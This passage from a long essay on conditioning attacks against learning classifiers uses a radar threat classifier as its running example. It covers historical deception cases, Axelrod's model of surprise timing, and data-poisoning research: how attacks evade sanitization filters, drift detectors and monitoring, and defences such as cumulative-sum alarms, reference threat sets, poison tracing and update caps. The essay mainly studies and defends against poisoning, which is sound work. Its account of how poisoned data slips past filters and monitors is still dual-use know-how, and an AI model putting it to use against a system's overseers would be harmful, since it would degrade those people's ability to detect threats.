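The first row includes only the preconception, expressed as a low prior, and the second includes only conditioning, because exercises have become common. Israel would react in either case. It stays passive only in the third row, which combines the preconception with conditioning.

Egypt's intentions are also unclear. Sadat later presented the May scare as part of a deception, but according to other accounts he planned an attack and postponed it. Ahram Online's *Strategic deception in the October War* says that the Egyptian plan sought to hide the preparations and to convince Israel that the Arabs had neither the will nor the means to fight. Repeated threats and mobilisations seem poorly suited to those aims, so some of the conditioning may have been a useful by-product of delay.

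### A radar filter and a mixed swarm

A Chinese high-altitude balloon crossed North America before a US fighter shot it down on 4 February 2023. General Glen VanHerck, who commanded the joint US-Canadian air defence organisation NORAD, explained that its radars used "velocity gates", which discard slow returns so that birds and weather do not fill the screen. NORAD had not detected earlier balloons and learned about them afterwards from intelligence agencies.

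NORAD then adjusted the filters and began to see more small, slow objects. Between 10 and 12 February, fighters shot down three of them, over Alaska, the Yukon and Lake Huron. President Biden later said they were most likely balloons belonging to companies, hobbyists or researchers.

There is no evidence that China conditioned anyone into choosing those settings. Engineers had fixed the filter in advance to remove clutter, and it did not learn. But it left the same blind spot that a filter widened during a staging campaign would leave. Closing that blind spot probably led to at least three missiles being fired at harmless balloons.

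Russia's decoy drones over Ukraine look more like staged objects, but their main purpose is the opposite, to look dangerous so that Ukraine wastes ammunition on them. Since 2024, Russia has sent cheap foam and plywood drones, of which the Gerbera is the best known, alongside armed Shahed-type drones. The Associated Press reported in November 2024 that unarmed decoys made up more than half of the drones sent against Ukraine.

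Some decoy types later carried explosives. Ukrainian military intelligence has said the Gerbera can carry a small warhead, and Lithuanian officials said that one that crashed in their country in July 2025 contained about two kilograms of explosives. Russia therefore has harmless and armed versions of the same airframe, which staging requires. But Russia mixed decoys with armed drones in the same raids from the start, so the Ukrainians never had a quiet period in which to learn that such drones were safe.

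Ukraine has kept shooting at the drones and has moved towards cheaper means such as truck-mounted machine guns, jamming and interceptor drones. This is a sound response to both conditioning and ordinary decoys. If three in four drones are unarmed, the chance that a given drone is armed is 25%, well above the 10% threshold in the counting example. Russia would have to send more than nine decoys for every armed drone to bring that chance below the threshold. If Ukraine halves the cost of engaging a harmless drone, the threshold falls to about 5%, and Russia would need more than 18 decoys.

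### When to use a deception that works only once

An attacker who has prepared a surprise must choose between using it now and saving it for something more important. Axelrod (1979) argued in *The Rational Timing of Surprise* that cracked codes, double agents and new weapons all pose this problem, because using them usually risks revealing them.

A simplified version of the model needs three quantities. Each event has stakes s, the attacker's gain from using the deception in it. The stakes vary by chance, and the attacker's choice does not influence them. Keeping the deception ready costs c per event. If the attacker waits, the deception survives until the next event with probability δ, and if the attacker uses it, it is gone. Its value V before the stakes of an event are known is then

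V = −c + the average of whichever is larger, s or δV

The attacker should strike when

s ≥ δV

This is a threshold rule: let every small opportunity pass, and take the first one that is large enough. Axelrod proved that such a rule is the best one in the full model and illustrated it with a dice game. The values he gives fit a game in which each roll costs $3.50 and the player can stop at any roll to collect $3 for each spot showing:

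| Stop at this number or higher | Average winnings | Average cost of rolls | Average profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10.50 | $3.50 | $7.00 |
| 2 | $12.00 | $4.20 | $7.80 |
| 3 | $13.50 | $5.25 | $8.25 |
| 4 | $15.00 | $7.00 | $8.00 |
| 5 | $16.50 | $10.50 | $6.00 |
| 6 | $18.00 | $21.00 | −$3.00 |

The best plan is to wait for a three. Greater patience wins more on each success but costs too much in between.

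In war the stakes vary much more than the faces of a die, which gives the attacker more reason to wait. Suppose that one encounter in a hundred is worth 100 to the attacker, the rest are worth 1, and there is no penalty for waiting itself. The attacker should let the small ones pass as long as the deception has slightly more than an even chance of surviving each of them. A staged campaign that nobody suspects would easily meet this condition.

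A defender can lower δ by adding sensors or rebuilding the classifier at unpredictable times. This makes the deception less valuable and gives the attacker reason to use it sooner and for a smaller gain. Axelrod makes a related point about peacetime. If the risk of exposure builds up each year and important events are rare, much of that risk falls between events. The deception's owner may then prefer to use it for a lesser aim, such as misleading the other side about which defences to buy.

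The model's weakest assumption here is that the stakes arise by chance. Egypt chose the date of its attack in 1973, and Germany chose when its ships would sail. An attacker who can create a high-stakes event does not have to wait for one, so the staging phase only has to last as long as the other preparations. Axelrod notes that a simple threshold may not be the best rule in broader models in which one event affects the likelihood of the next. An attacker might hold back during a serious crisis because that crisis makes a more serious one more likely.

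Axelrod expected leaders to be most overconfident in their predictions when the stakes become large. He also suggested that better observation technology might increase the scope for deception. A defender who records every passing aircraft gives an adversary many more chances to supply misleading data.

### An enemy who behaves like a friend

*A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel 1985) considers someone who is unsure of another party's motives and can judge them only by that party's actions. Reliable behaviour builds a reputation, which gives an enemy a reason to act like a friend for a while, and Sobel describes when that reputation is worth exploiting. The defender in Axelrod's problem, by contrast, does not have to decide whom to trust.

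In a simple two-type version, the other party is a friend with probability p and an enemy otherwise. Each round has known stakes x. A friend always behaves well. An enemy can betray the observer and gain x, but nobody will trust it again. Let W be what continued trust is worth to the enemy in later rounds, after allowing for delay and the risk of discovery. The enemy behaves well as long as

x < W

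and betrays the observer once the stakes reach W. The observer, meanwhile, updates its opinion by Bayes' theorem. If an enemy would behave well in a given round with probability q, then after seeing good behaviour the probability of a friend becomes

p′ = p ÷ (p + (1 − p) × q)

Good behaviour is evidence only to the extent that an enemy would have behaved differently. If p starts at 0.5 and an enemy would betray the observer a fifth of the time, then q = 0.8, and ten good rounds raise p to about 0.90. If the stakes are so low that an enemy would never betray the observer, then q = 1 and p stays at 0.5 however many good rounds there are.

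The defender of the coastal radar can therefore learn almost nothing from 201 quiet visits during a peaceful spring about whether a patient adversary is sending them. The counting classifier still stops raising alarms because of those visits. That is reasonable if the visits come from survey companies, whose behaviour does not depend on how many warships are in the harbour.

The conclusion is less absolute when adversaries vary in patience. Suppose the defender puts the chance that a hostile state is sending the aircraft at 30%, and that such a state would attack on 1% of visits even when little was at stake. After 201 harmless visits, the chance that the sender is hostile falls to about 5%. The visits have ruled out most of the impatient adversaries, and those that remain are willing to wait for a major target, so the defender should expect fewer but more damaging attacks.

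A defender can learn more from the same records by considering what an attack would have achieved on each day. A harmless flight past an empty harbour should count for very little. One past a crowded harbour during a crisis should count for more, because an adversary would have been giving up a real opportunity, though it might have been waiting for a better one. A record built up at low stakes should therefore not be enough to suppress an alarm at high stakes. Classifiers that learn only from speed, height, reflection and route cannot apply this rule, because none of those features measures what is at stake.

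### When the observer is a learning machine

People and classifiers can both learn the wrong lesson from harmless events. One difference is how quickly they learn it. British operators had weeks to get used to jamming, and Israel's leaders had months of false alarms. A classifier that updates after every object can change its answer as fast as an adversary can fly objects past it, but one that updates twice a year stays the same between updates, even if its crew gets bored.

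The difference in scale matters more. In 1942 different operators watched different screens, and some suspected something was wrong. If a military trains one model on pooled recordings and installs it at every radar station, staged flights along one quiet coast can change how it classifies aircraft at all of them. The adversary can then strike hundreds of kilometres away, where the station's crew has never seen one of the harmless aircraft.

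A single model is also more consistent than a group of people, because it gives the same answer whenever it receives the same measurements. This makes testing easier for the defender but makes the attack more dependable. In October 1973 most of the senior analysts disagreed with their agency's reassuring estimate, and a better procedure would have brought that disagreement to the leaders. A network of identical classifiers would produce no such disagreement, so the defender would have to create it, for example by running an older version or a differently trained model alongside the current one.

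A classifier's main advantage over human observers is that its earlier states can be kept intact. The inquiry into the Channel Dash had to question witnesses, from air marshals to leading airmen, about what they had known and thought. Engineers who have kept every version of a classifier can find the exact update that changed its answer and restore the previous version within hours. Doing so brings back the old false alarms and discards anything useful the classifier has learned since. It also has no effect on the crew, who may ignore the restored alarm.

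## Detecting a staged campaign

Restoring an old version of a classifier helps only once someone suspects the new one, and routine checks on training data are unlikely to raise suspicion. A label audit finds no errors because the labels are correct. An outlier filter discards recordings that look unlike the rest, so it is likely to miss staged aircraft, which resemble ordinary civil traffic and each other. A defender is more likely to notice the campaign as a whole than any single recording.

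### Filters that look for odd examples

Outlier filters once looked like a promising defence. *Detection of Adversarial Training Examples in Poisoning Attacks through Anomaly Detection* (Paudice, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2018) tested them against attacks that placed each poisoned example wherever it would do the most damage. These examples were usually far from any genuine data, so a filter could remove them and prevent most of the harm. Ordinary examples with false labels did less damage in theory but were much harder to find.

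In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) designed attacks to evade five common data filters. Each filter removed the most unusual 5% of examples in each class before a linear classifier learned from the rest.

| The filter discards examples that are | How the attack got past it |
|---|---|
| far from the average of their class | It kept every poisoned example within the allowed distance |
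| far from that average along the line joining the two class averages | The same |
| a poor fit to a model trained on all the data | It placed the examples together, so the model had more reason to fit them |
| outside the main patterns of variation in the data | It placed them together, so they became one of the patterns |
| far from their fifth-nearest neighbour | It placed them together, so each had close neighbours |

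Adding 3% poisoned data raised a spam classifier's error rate from 3% to 24% and a film review classifier's from 12% to 29%, whichever filter the defender applied to the data. The attacks were weaker on images. The error rate rose from 1% to 8% for telling dogs from fish, and hardly changed for telling handwritten ones from sevens. Filters can therefore limit the damage on some kinds of data, possibly where the classes are far apart.

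The attacker in these tests knew the training data, the test data and the training method, and could choose the labels. An adversary who stages harmless flights has none of these advantages. But Koh and colleagues had to compute where to put their examples to make them cluster, while one type of aircraft flying one route produces near-duplicates anyway. After six such flights, each recording has five close neighbours and passes the last filter in the table.

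A filter could even help the adversary by discarding records of genuine aircraft. The counting example ended with 271 harmless records, so a filter that discarded the most unusual 5% would remove about 14, most of them probably genuine.

Later defences look for subtler signs than distance from the average. Some search the network's internal representation for outliers, and others, such as the Dutch AutoDetect method, look for a planted pattern. *TraceGuard* (2026) describes a filter that checks whether several features agree in ranking an example as suspicious. Its tests compared different ways of removing the same amount of data, and the benefit came from which examples were removed. *SAGE* (2026) cleans training data by comparing it with verified examples. A staged survey drone would closely match a verified harmless one, so a comparison with harmless examples alone would clear it. Comparing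 it with verified hostile examples as well would at least show that it resembles a threat.

### What a campaign leaves behind

A staged campaign requires many objects, so the defender sees more objects of one kind, often concentrated at certain times, on one stretch of coast or from one launching area. The defender also accumulates harmless examples that closely resemble known threats.

A staged campaign is easier to detect when the defender counts a narrow category of aircraft. Suppose that a radar records about 400 aircraft of all kinds in a week, give or take 20 by chance. Nine extra aircraft would be too few to notice. If the defender counts only small, slow aircraft on one route, where there are usually four a week, the same nine raise the count to 13. Chance variation in that count is only about two, so the rise is more than four times as large.

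The build-up of harmless examples near known threats is the most direct warning, because it measures how close the classifier is to changing its answer. In the counting example, the records begin with 70 harmless aircraft and 30 hostile ones, a ratio of 2.3 to 1, and the alarm stops once the ratio passes 9 to 1. A defender who investigated at 5 to 1 would start after 80 staged flights, when the attacker still needed 121 more to stop the alarm. The ratio doesn't distinguish staged flights from innocent new traffic, such as a survey company's aircraft, but a classifier that is about to stop raising alarms for a known type of threat deserves attention in either case.

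### A running total of weekly counts

A single busy week proves little, and a slow campaign may never produce one. The cumulative-sum alarm, a standard tool of quality control, adds up small excesses over many weeks. Suppose that aircraft of one kind normally arrive at an average of four a week, and that the defender wants to notice a rise to r a week. Each week, with x arrivals, gets the score

x × ln(r/4) − (r − 4)

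This is the logarithm of how much more likely x arrivals would be at the higher rate than at the normal one, if aircraft arrive independently. The defender adds each score to a running total, resets the total to zero whenever it would become negative, and investigates when it reaches 5. For a rise to 12 a week, the score is about 1.1x − 8:

| Week | Aircraft | Score | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
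| 1 | 4 | −3.6 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | −4.7 | 0 |
| 3 | 9 | +1.9 | 1.9 |
| 4 | 11 | +4.1 | 6.0, alarm |

Dividing 5 by the average weekly gain gives a rough detection time. The table below compares it with the time the classifier takes to stop raising alarms in peacetime. In peacetime every arrival is harmless and the classifier forgets 1% with each one, so 110 arrivals are enough to stop the alarms.

| Aircraft per week after the rise | Average weekly gain | Weeks until the count alarm | Weeks until the classifier stops raising alarms |
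|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.12 | 43 | 22 |
| 6 | 0.43 | 12 | 18 |
| 8 | 1.55 | 3 | 14 |
| 12 | 5.18 | 1 | 9 |

An adversary who adds one staged aircraft a week finishes long before the count alarm sounds, but one who adds two does not. Adding one a week achieves little, though, because ordinary harmless traffic alone would silence this classifier in 28 weeks. In wartime, when genuine attacks keep refreshing the classifier's memory, the adversary needed at least nine staged aircraft a week for about 25 weeks. That would make 13 arrivals a week, and the count alarm would probably sound within the first two weeks.

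These detection times are approximate. They leave out the resets to zero, which make small rises quicker to detect, and they are calculated as if time were continuous, although the defender counts once a week. At 12 aircraft a week, the alarm sounds in the first week just over half the time, and the average delay is a little under two weeks. Each row also applies only if the defender chose the right r in advance. In practice, a defender would run several totals at once, some set for small rises and others for large ones.

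False alarms are rare in theory. If traffic really averages four a week, the alarm for a rise to 12 goes off by chance about once in 18 years. A defender who watches 50 combinations of aircraft type and route should expect a false alarm every four or five months, which is still manageable.

Real traffic is less regular than this. If good weather doubles the normal rate to eight a week every summer, the same alarm will sound after about six weeks with no adversary. The defender can use a different baseline for each season, but updating the baseline from recent weeks is risky because a slow campaign would then raise it along with the count.

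The alarm also has to sound before the poisoned data reaches the model. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026), a paper on fraud detection, points out that when reliable labels arrive late, poisoned data may enter retraining before anyone notices it. If the model is updated monthly, an alarm that takes 43 weeks would come after about ten updates.

### A sharp threshold for gradual change

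Slow change can escape other kinds of alarm too. In *The Boiling Frog Threshold*, Hong (2026) studied four simulated walking robots. Each had a network that predicted its next sensor readings and a detector that checked for unusually large prediction errors. After 300 normal steps, Hong added to the velocity readings an error that grew by a fixed amount with each step, and repeated the test with 16 rates of growth.

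The detection rate did not rise in proportion to the drift. It stayed near 0% while the drift was slow, then jumped to nearly 100% over a narrow range. The same S-shaped curve appeared with three types of detector and three sizes of prediction network, but the jump came at very different places:

| Simulated robot | Growth per step at which detection set in | Other findings |
|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.0001–0.001 | Drift stood out clearly from noise |
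| HalfCheetah | 0.0003–0.004 | Drift stood out clearly from noise |
| Walker2d | 0.0003–0.003 | Detectors raised false alarms in 12–44% of runs |
| Hopper | 0.007–0.012 | The robot often fell over before any alarm |

Settings that predicted the threshold well for one robot did not predict it well for the others. The accuracy of the prediction network did not reliably predict it either, since Hopper had the most accurate network and the highest threshold. A defender therefore has to measure the threshold on the actual system, by adding artificial drift to old recordings and seeing when the alarm sounds.

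A threshold probably exists for a radar too, because the weekly count alarm has one. When the alarm's score is set for a rise to 12, its running total tends to climb if traffic exceeds about 7.3 aircraft a week and to fall back to zero below that, so it catches slower campaigns only by chance. The numbers from the robots do not apply to a radar, because the robots' sensors gave false readings, while a radar reports staged aircraft correctly. The robots' prediction networks also stayed fixed during the tests. A model that keeps learning would adjust to the drift and might make it harder to notice.

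Hong also found that no detector noticed an error that rose and fell in a regular wave, even at the largest size tested. Hong attributes this to positive and negative deviations cancelling out, which is doubtful because the detectors used squared prediction errors, which cannot cancel. In any case, a count of aircraft should be less vulnerable to this trick. An adversary can send 16 staged aircraft one week and none the next, but staged aircraft can only add to the count, so the average still rises unless the adversary also controls some of the normal traffic and can reduce it to compensate.

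In the same study, cumulative-sum alarms went off in more than 95% of runs with no drift, because the prediction errors varied over time even in normal conditions. Summer traffic is a milder form of the same problem, so a defender should test the count alarm on several years of past traffic before relying on it.

### Telling a campaign from ordinary change

A drift alarm shows that something has changed, but a new ferry inspection service and a staged campaign can produce the same change. *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (Korycki and Krawczyk, 2020) argues that existing drift detectors cannot separate natural drift from adversarial drift. The detectors measure how far new data differs from old data without examining what the new data contains. Isolated poisoned examples may still show up as outliers, but a coherent group of them,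 which is what a staged campaign produces, looks like a genuine new pattern.

Researchers built a detector that learns a compressed description of the data stream, gives less weight to extreme examples and switches off inputs that look corrupted. They compared it with five standard detectors on 12 data streams, using each detector to decide when a classifier should adapt and measuring how accurate the classifier stayed. With false labels on up to 25% of the data, many of the classifiers guided by standard detectors were little more accurate than guessing. The classifier guided by the new detector showed no sharp decline in accuracy on any stream.

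That result is encouraging for false labels, but we can infer little from it about staging. A staged aircraft is neither extreme nor corrupted, so neither safeguard would reduce its influence. Korycki and Krawczyk also expect an attacker to supply only a small part of the data, whereas nine staged aircraft among 13 are the majority.

Many standard detectors raise an alarm when the classifier's mistakes become more frequent. During a staging phase, its visible mistakes become rarer, so these detectors can miss the campaign.

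Even when such a detector raises an alarm, it may point to the wrong data. *Online AutoML* (2026) reports tests on network traffic from internet-connected devices, using a detector that measures the gap between a model's successive mistakes. When the attacker changed labels, none of the drift alarms coincided with a poisoned example. When the attacker added noise to 40% of the data, one of an ordinary model's 24 alarms did. Exact matching is a strict test because an alarm responds to a series of mistakes and may come some time after their cause. But an analyst who inspected only the example that set off each alarm would have learned almost nothing about the attack.

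*Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* (2018) distinguishes drift that is independent of the classifier from drift caused by an adversary who studies the classifier and aims the change at it. Most detection methods assume the first kind. To detect the second, the paper describes a method called margin density, which tracks how much new data falls close to the classifier's decision boundary, where the classifier is least certain. An adversary needs aircraft that resemble a weapon, while a new survey company might fly anything, so a rise in aircraft that fall near the decision boundary is more suspicious than the same rise elsewhere. An honest company may still happen to fly the same airframe.

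The defender could also watch how the traffic responds to patrols. A survey company has no reason to change its schedule when patrols stop inspecting its aircraft, but an adversary may take the lack of inspections as a sign that the staging has worked. Holding back patrols as a test would be dangerous, because the adversary might respond by striking.

Attackers can exploit drift detectors to get poisoned data into a training set. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) examines a common arrangement in software security. A detector picks out the programs that differ most from the training data, analysts inspect and label them, and the classifier retrains on them. The attacker submits harmless programs that carry a hidden trigger, and the analysts correctly label them harmless. The attacker benefits from making these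 programs unusual, since that makes the detector more likely to select them. A radar unit that sent its least familiar tracks to analysts first would likewise prioritize a new type of staged aircraft.

The arrangement also makes the final attack harder, because the malicious program must both fool the classifier and stay out of the few hundred most unusual programs that analysts inspect. Yang and colleagues found cases in which an attack that worked on the classifier worked poorly on the drift detector. An adversary with staged aircraft would face this obstacle only if the strike aircraft still looked unfamiliar, which the staging is meant to prevent. Keeping the drift detector on its original training data, without adding the staged flights, would preserve the obstacle.

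### The reference threat set

The defender needs to test every updated model on a reference threat set, a fixed, protected collection of known hostile recordings, to see whether the update has made the classifier worse at recognising threats. Monitoring the traffic cannot show this. Bursztein recommended a fixed test set of known attacks for spam filters for the same purpose.

Suppose that the set contains 200 independent recordings and that the classifier has been recognising 95% of them. After an update it recognises 90%. The standard error of a 95% rate over 200 recordings is

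√(0.95 × 0.05 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.015

or about 1.5 percentage points. The fall of five points is therefore about three standard errors, which is unlikely to be chance.

This calculation treats the old 95% as exact. Comparing the two models recording by recording is better, since both were tested on the same recordings. If the new model misses ten recordings that the old one recognised and recognises none that the old one missed, the probability of a result this one-sided by chance is about 0.1%. If it misses 15 that the old one recognised but recognises five that the old one missed, the overall fall is the same but the probability is about 2%, so the evidence that the update caused the fall is weaker.

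The recordings need to be independent. If the classifier tends to get all the recordings of one aircraft right or all of them wrong, two hundred recordings of only ten aircraft may contain little more information than ten recordings. The standard error would then be about seven points, and a fall of five points could easily be due to chance.

Defenders should also report results separately for each kind of threat, because a complete failure on a rare kind barely changes the overall rate. Each kind needs enough recordings to make its result meaningful.

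Two other choices make the test more sensitive:

- **Compare each update with a fixed early version as well as with the last one.** Ten successive updates that each lose one recording would all look harmless, although together they produce the five-point fall.
- **Record the estimated probability of hostility as well as the alarm.** In the counting example, the estimate falls from 0.30 to 0.15 after 100 staged aircraft, while the alarm still sounds every time. A test that recorded only alarms would show no change until the 201st aircraft, when every hostile aircraft of that kind would be missed at once.

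Engineers must keep the reference recordings out of the training data. Otherwise a model could memorise them and pass the test while missing other aircraft of the same kind. Old recordings also lose value when the radar changes, because new equipment may measure the same aircraft differently.

The most serious gap is threats that nobody has recorded. An adversary with a new weapon could stage harmless flights that resemble it, and a classifier could lose its ability to flag such aircraft without its score on the reference set dropping. The test protects best against known weapons, so an adversary who suspects that the test exists has a reason to use a new one. The adversary would lose little by doing so, although a new airframe may attract more attention from analysts.

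### Tracing a missed threat to its causes

If a strike succeeds, the defender will want to know which training examples made the classifier miss it. Testing every possible group of examples would take far too long. Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022), in *Poison Forensics*, developed a faster method that starts from the missed input and repeatedly rules out innocent data:

1. For each training example, the software estimates how the model would change if it had never learned from that example.
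2. It sorts the examples into two groups with similar effects on the model.
3. It makes the model approximately forget one group, and checks its answer to the missed input again.
4. If the model is at least as confident in the wrong answer as before, that group did not cause the error, and the software sets it aside.
5. It divides the remaining examples again, and stops when it can rule out no more.

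In one test on small photographs, a measure of the model's uncertainty about the wrong answer started at 0.09. It fell to 0.02 when the model unlearned a clean group of training images and rose to 6.91 when it unlearned a poisoned group.

Across nine combinations of attack and dataset, at least 98.4% of the examples the method flagged were poisoned, and it found at least 96.8% of all poisoned examples. Four of the five tests with correct labels used images, and the fifth used malware. On those four image tests, two existing outlier methods did much worse, and only 35% to 58% of the examples they flagged were poisoned. Tracing took between two minutes and three and a half hours. When Shan and colleagues let attackers try to disguise their data, the method's scores on both measures stayed above 91% whenever the attack still worked.

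The method can also help distinguish poisoning from evasion. If forgetting either of the first two groups changes the wrong answer, the error probably did not come from poisoned data. In tests with evasion attacks and ordinary mistakes, the method never wrongly reported poisoning. A simpler check is to run the missed recording through an older version of the classifier. The method complements that check and works even if the defender has kept no older version, but it requires the complete training data.

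Staged aircraft would be harder to trace than the poisoned examples in these tests. The attackers had altered those examples, so they affected the model differently from genuine data. A staged survey drone has the same effect as a genuine one, so the method would probably put them in the same group. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) describes a search for poisoned examples that were very similar to the clean ones in the data used to adjust a language model. Methods that rely on gradients (estimates of how each example pushes the model's weights), as Shan and colleagues' method does, did consistently poorly. A newer method that also uses the model's internal representations found the poisoned examples with nearly 100% precision, but those examples contained a planted trigger, which a staged aircraft lacks.

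Other work identifies who supplied the poisoned data rather than which examples are poisoned. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2025) does this for a model that many participants train together without pooling their data. If several radar stations trained a classifier this way, a similar method might show which station had observed the staged aircraft. *Beware What You Autocomplete* (2026) notes that such methods typically need a record of each participant's contributions during training, so the defender would have to start keeping one before the attack.

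Records of origin matter even more when the suspicious examples are all genuine recordings. Suppose tracing flags all 271 harmless aircraft in the counting example. If the defender deletes them, only the 30 hostile records remain, and the classifier will treat every small, slow aircraft as certainly hostile. To restore the original estimate of 0.30, the defender has to know which 201 were staged, which requires information about flight plans, launch sites and registered owners that the radar recordings do not contain.

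Those records can also mislead. Shan and colleagues warn of "false flag" attacks, in which someone arranges an error so that tracing leads to an innocent supplier. They recommend that a person confirm the result of the trace before anyone acts on it. An adversary could do something similar by hiring a civilian survey company to fly the staged aircraft.

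## Limiting how far new data can move the classifier

A defender can also limit how much any new data changes the classifier. These limits work even if nobody notices the campaign. An alarm on the traffic may sound too late, and a patient adversary can avoid it by keeping the weekly count low. However, the limits also slow learning from legitimate data, because they apply equally to genuine and staged survey aircraft.

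### Simple limits and their costs

Freezing the model is the surest limit, since staged flights cannot change a classifier that no longer learns, but a frozen model goes out of date as conditions change. *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors* (Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues, 2022) cites an industrial test plant where conditions changed so much between two recordings that a detector trained on the older one became useless. A defender could freeze only part of the classifier, letting it keep learning about airliners and birds while its answers stay fixed for anything that resembles a known weapon. New harmless aircraft that resemble one would then raise alarms indefinitely, and the crew might respond by widening a filter.

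A cap on each update is milder. Suppose that no monthly update may lower the estimated probability of hostility by more than a tenth of its current value. In the counting example, the estimate then takes at least 11 months to fall from 0.30 to below 0.10, however many aircraft the adversary sends. The cap gives other defences time to work but doesn't stop the campaign, so the defender also needs a floor, such as a rule that updates may not take the estimate below half its original value without someone's approval.

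Engineers can apply a similar cap during training by limiting, or "clipping", how far each example can adjust the model's weights. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) calculates a guaranteed accuracy for models trained this way, which is the minimum under the worst possible poisoning. In a test on retinal scans, about 600 false labels in a batch of 6,000 were enough to lower the guaranteed accuracy to the model's accuracy before the update. With more false labels, the defender has no guarantee that updating the model is better than freezing it. Changing the clipping setting raised the guaranteed accuracy but lowered ordinary accuracy. The test covered altered and mislabelled images, whereas a staged flight adds an unaltered, correctly labelled example.

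Another option is to keep old hostile examples in every training round. Suppose harmless records lose 1% of their weight with each new arrival, but the 30 hostile records keep their full weight. The harmless records can then never weigh more than 100 in total, so the estimate cannot fall below 30 ÷ 130, or 0.23. Even 12 permanent hostile records would keep the alarm on. The drawback is that the alarm also stays on if the threat really disappears. The reference threat set must also consist of recordings other than the permanent ones.

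A defender can also require stronger evidence to lower a threat rating than to raise it. For example, a harmless record could count for only a fifth as much as a hostile one unless someone has established who flew the aircraft. Honest operators who file flight plans would keep their full weight, and only unexplained flights would lose influence. The table shows how many unexplained staged objects it takes to stop the alarm under each rule:

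| Rule | With no forgetting | With 1% decay |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 201 | 110 |
| Unexplained harmless records count one fifth | 1,001 | 239 |
| Hostile records never fade | 201 | The alarm never stops |
| Both rules | 1,001 | The alarm never stops |

Discounting new records helps much less when the classifier forgets old ones, because the hostile records fade at the same rate however little weight the new ones get. Discounting also slows learning from genuine data. If four genuine but unexplained aircraft arrive each week, a classifier with no forgetting takes almost five years to classify them as harmless, compared with about one year without discounting.

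Setting the prior from intelligence instead of recent counts adds little protection on its own. In the earlier arithmetic, it only raises the number of staged objects an adversary needs from 201 to 286, because the learned features still change. Intelligence is more useful for setting q, the separate probability of a strike, because the final estimate can never fall below q. But intelligence can be wrong, as Israel's was in 1973.

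### Rejecting data that makes the model worse

Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, proposed testing new data before learning from it. They called the method "reject on negative impact":

1. Train a model on data believed to be clean.
2. Train a second model on the same data plus the new message or batch.
3. Compare the two on test examples with known answers.
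4. Discard the new data if it makes the model substantially worse.

The defence was designed for the attack that had made the SpamBayes filter useless. In one version of that attack, each message contained an English dictionary of 98,568 words and was added to the training data as spam, so the filter learned to associate ordinary words with spam. The defence substantially reduced the damage. It ran with only 20 training messages and 50 test messages, so one new message made up about 5% of the training data and had an effect large enough to measure.

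A staged aircraft affects the estimate exactly as a genuine harmless one would. Adding either to a sample of 20 records, six of them hostile, lowers the estimate from 0.30 to 6 ÷ 21, or about 0.29. As with the reference threat set, the test has to use known hostile recordings and compare the estimated probabilities as well as the alarms.

An attacker can also get past a limit on each batch by submitting smaller batches. Suppose the defender rejects any batch that lowers the classifier's estimate for known threats by more than 0.01. A batch of four staged aircraft fails at first, but a batch of three passes, and so does the next batch of three. The defender can prevent this by measuring each drop against a fixed early version of the classifier. Once the total drop reaches the limit, however, the defender has to reject every further harmless aircraft of that kind, including those of an honest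 survey company.

The method also depends on a clean starting set. Miller and colleagues describe a harder case, in which the data may have been poisoned from the beginning and the defender has no timestamps or records of origin to show which part is clean. A radar unit that begins keeping records after a poisoning campaign has started would be in that position.

### Measured resistance to gradual poisoning

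The best-known early test of a defence against slow poisoning concerns computer networks. In *ANTIDOTE*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) studied a detector that watches the traffic on a large network for attacks. The detector uses principal component analysis (PCA) to find the main patterns in which normal traffic varies, and it flags traffic when the part that doesn't fit those patterns is too large. An attacker who plans to flood one route first sends junk traffic along it, so that the detector counts large swings on that route as normal.

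This attack resembles staging more closely than most poisoning experiments do, because the junk is real traffic, it does no harm by itself, and the attacker needs no access to the detector. An attacker who increased the junk by only 5% a week had a 50% chance of evading the ordinary detector after three weeks.

PCA is vulnerable because it measures variation by squaring each deviation from the average, so a few large values can dominate the result. Rubinstein and colleagues replaced this with a measure based on medians, which a few extreme values barely affect. At moderate levels of poisoning, the new detector performed far better than the ordinary one, which was little better than guessing.

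A median is guaranteed to stay within the range of the genuine values only if fewer than half of the values are poisoned. If nine staged aircraft and four genuine ones fly past in a week, the median aircraft is a staged one. A defender on a quiet coast could take the median over a longer period, or over many stations, so that staged flights are again a minority.

Kravchik and Shabtai (2020), in *Can't Boil This Frog*, reached a more optimistic conclusion about industrial plants. Their detector was an autoencoder, a network that compresses and rebuilds its input, as in AutoDetect. It learned how a plant's sensor readings normally vary together and retrained regularly on new readings that had raised no alarm. The attacker controlled a sensor, knew every detail of the model and its training schedule, and fed in false readings that moved gradually towards those of the planned attack.

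The first experiments used artificial wave signals. Hiding a distortion of 0.4 on a wave with an amplitude of 1 took more poisoned samples than the training set had clean ones, and larger distortions always raised an alarm. The number of poisoned samples needed grew almost in proportion to the amount of clean data, as it does in the counting example with no forgetting.

They then used recordings from a small water treatment plant built for research, with ten attacks that falsified sensor readings. They could not hide any of the attacks at full size. They could hide four after shrinking them to between 34% and 70% of their original size, and one of these needed no poison because the detector already missed the smaller version. Adding two related sensors to the model stopped the other three, and halving the alarm threshold exposed the fourth.

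The later work by Kravchik and colleagues is less reassuring. They describe the same two attack methods, which they present as the first successful poisoning of such detectors, test them on more data and on a simulated chemical plant, and propose countermeasures. They also point out that a working plant is harder to poison than a recording, because its controls react to the false readings and may expose them.

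Much of this resistance comes from the physical relationships between sensor readings. If a false reading shows a water tank filling while the flow meter shows no water entering, the two readings contradict each other. A staged aircraft causes no such contradiction, because it really is small, slow and low, and every sensor reading is consistent with that.

### A guarantee from many separate models

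These experiments show how a defence performed against particular attacks, and a better attack might still defeat it. A robustness certificate is a proof that a given decision cannot change if at most a stated amount of the training data is adversarial. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, introduced the method on which much later work builds. With 100 models, it works like this:

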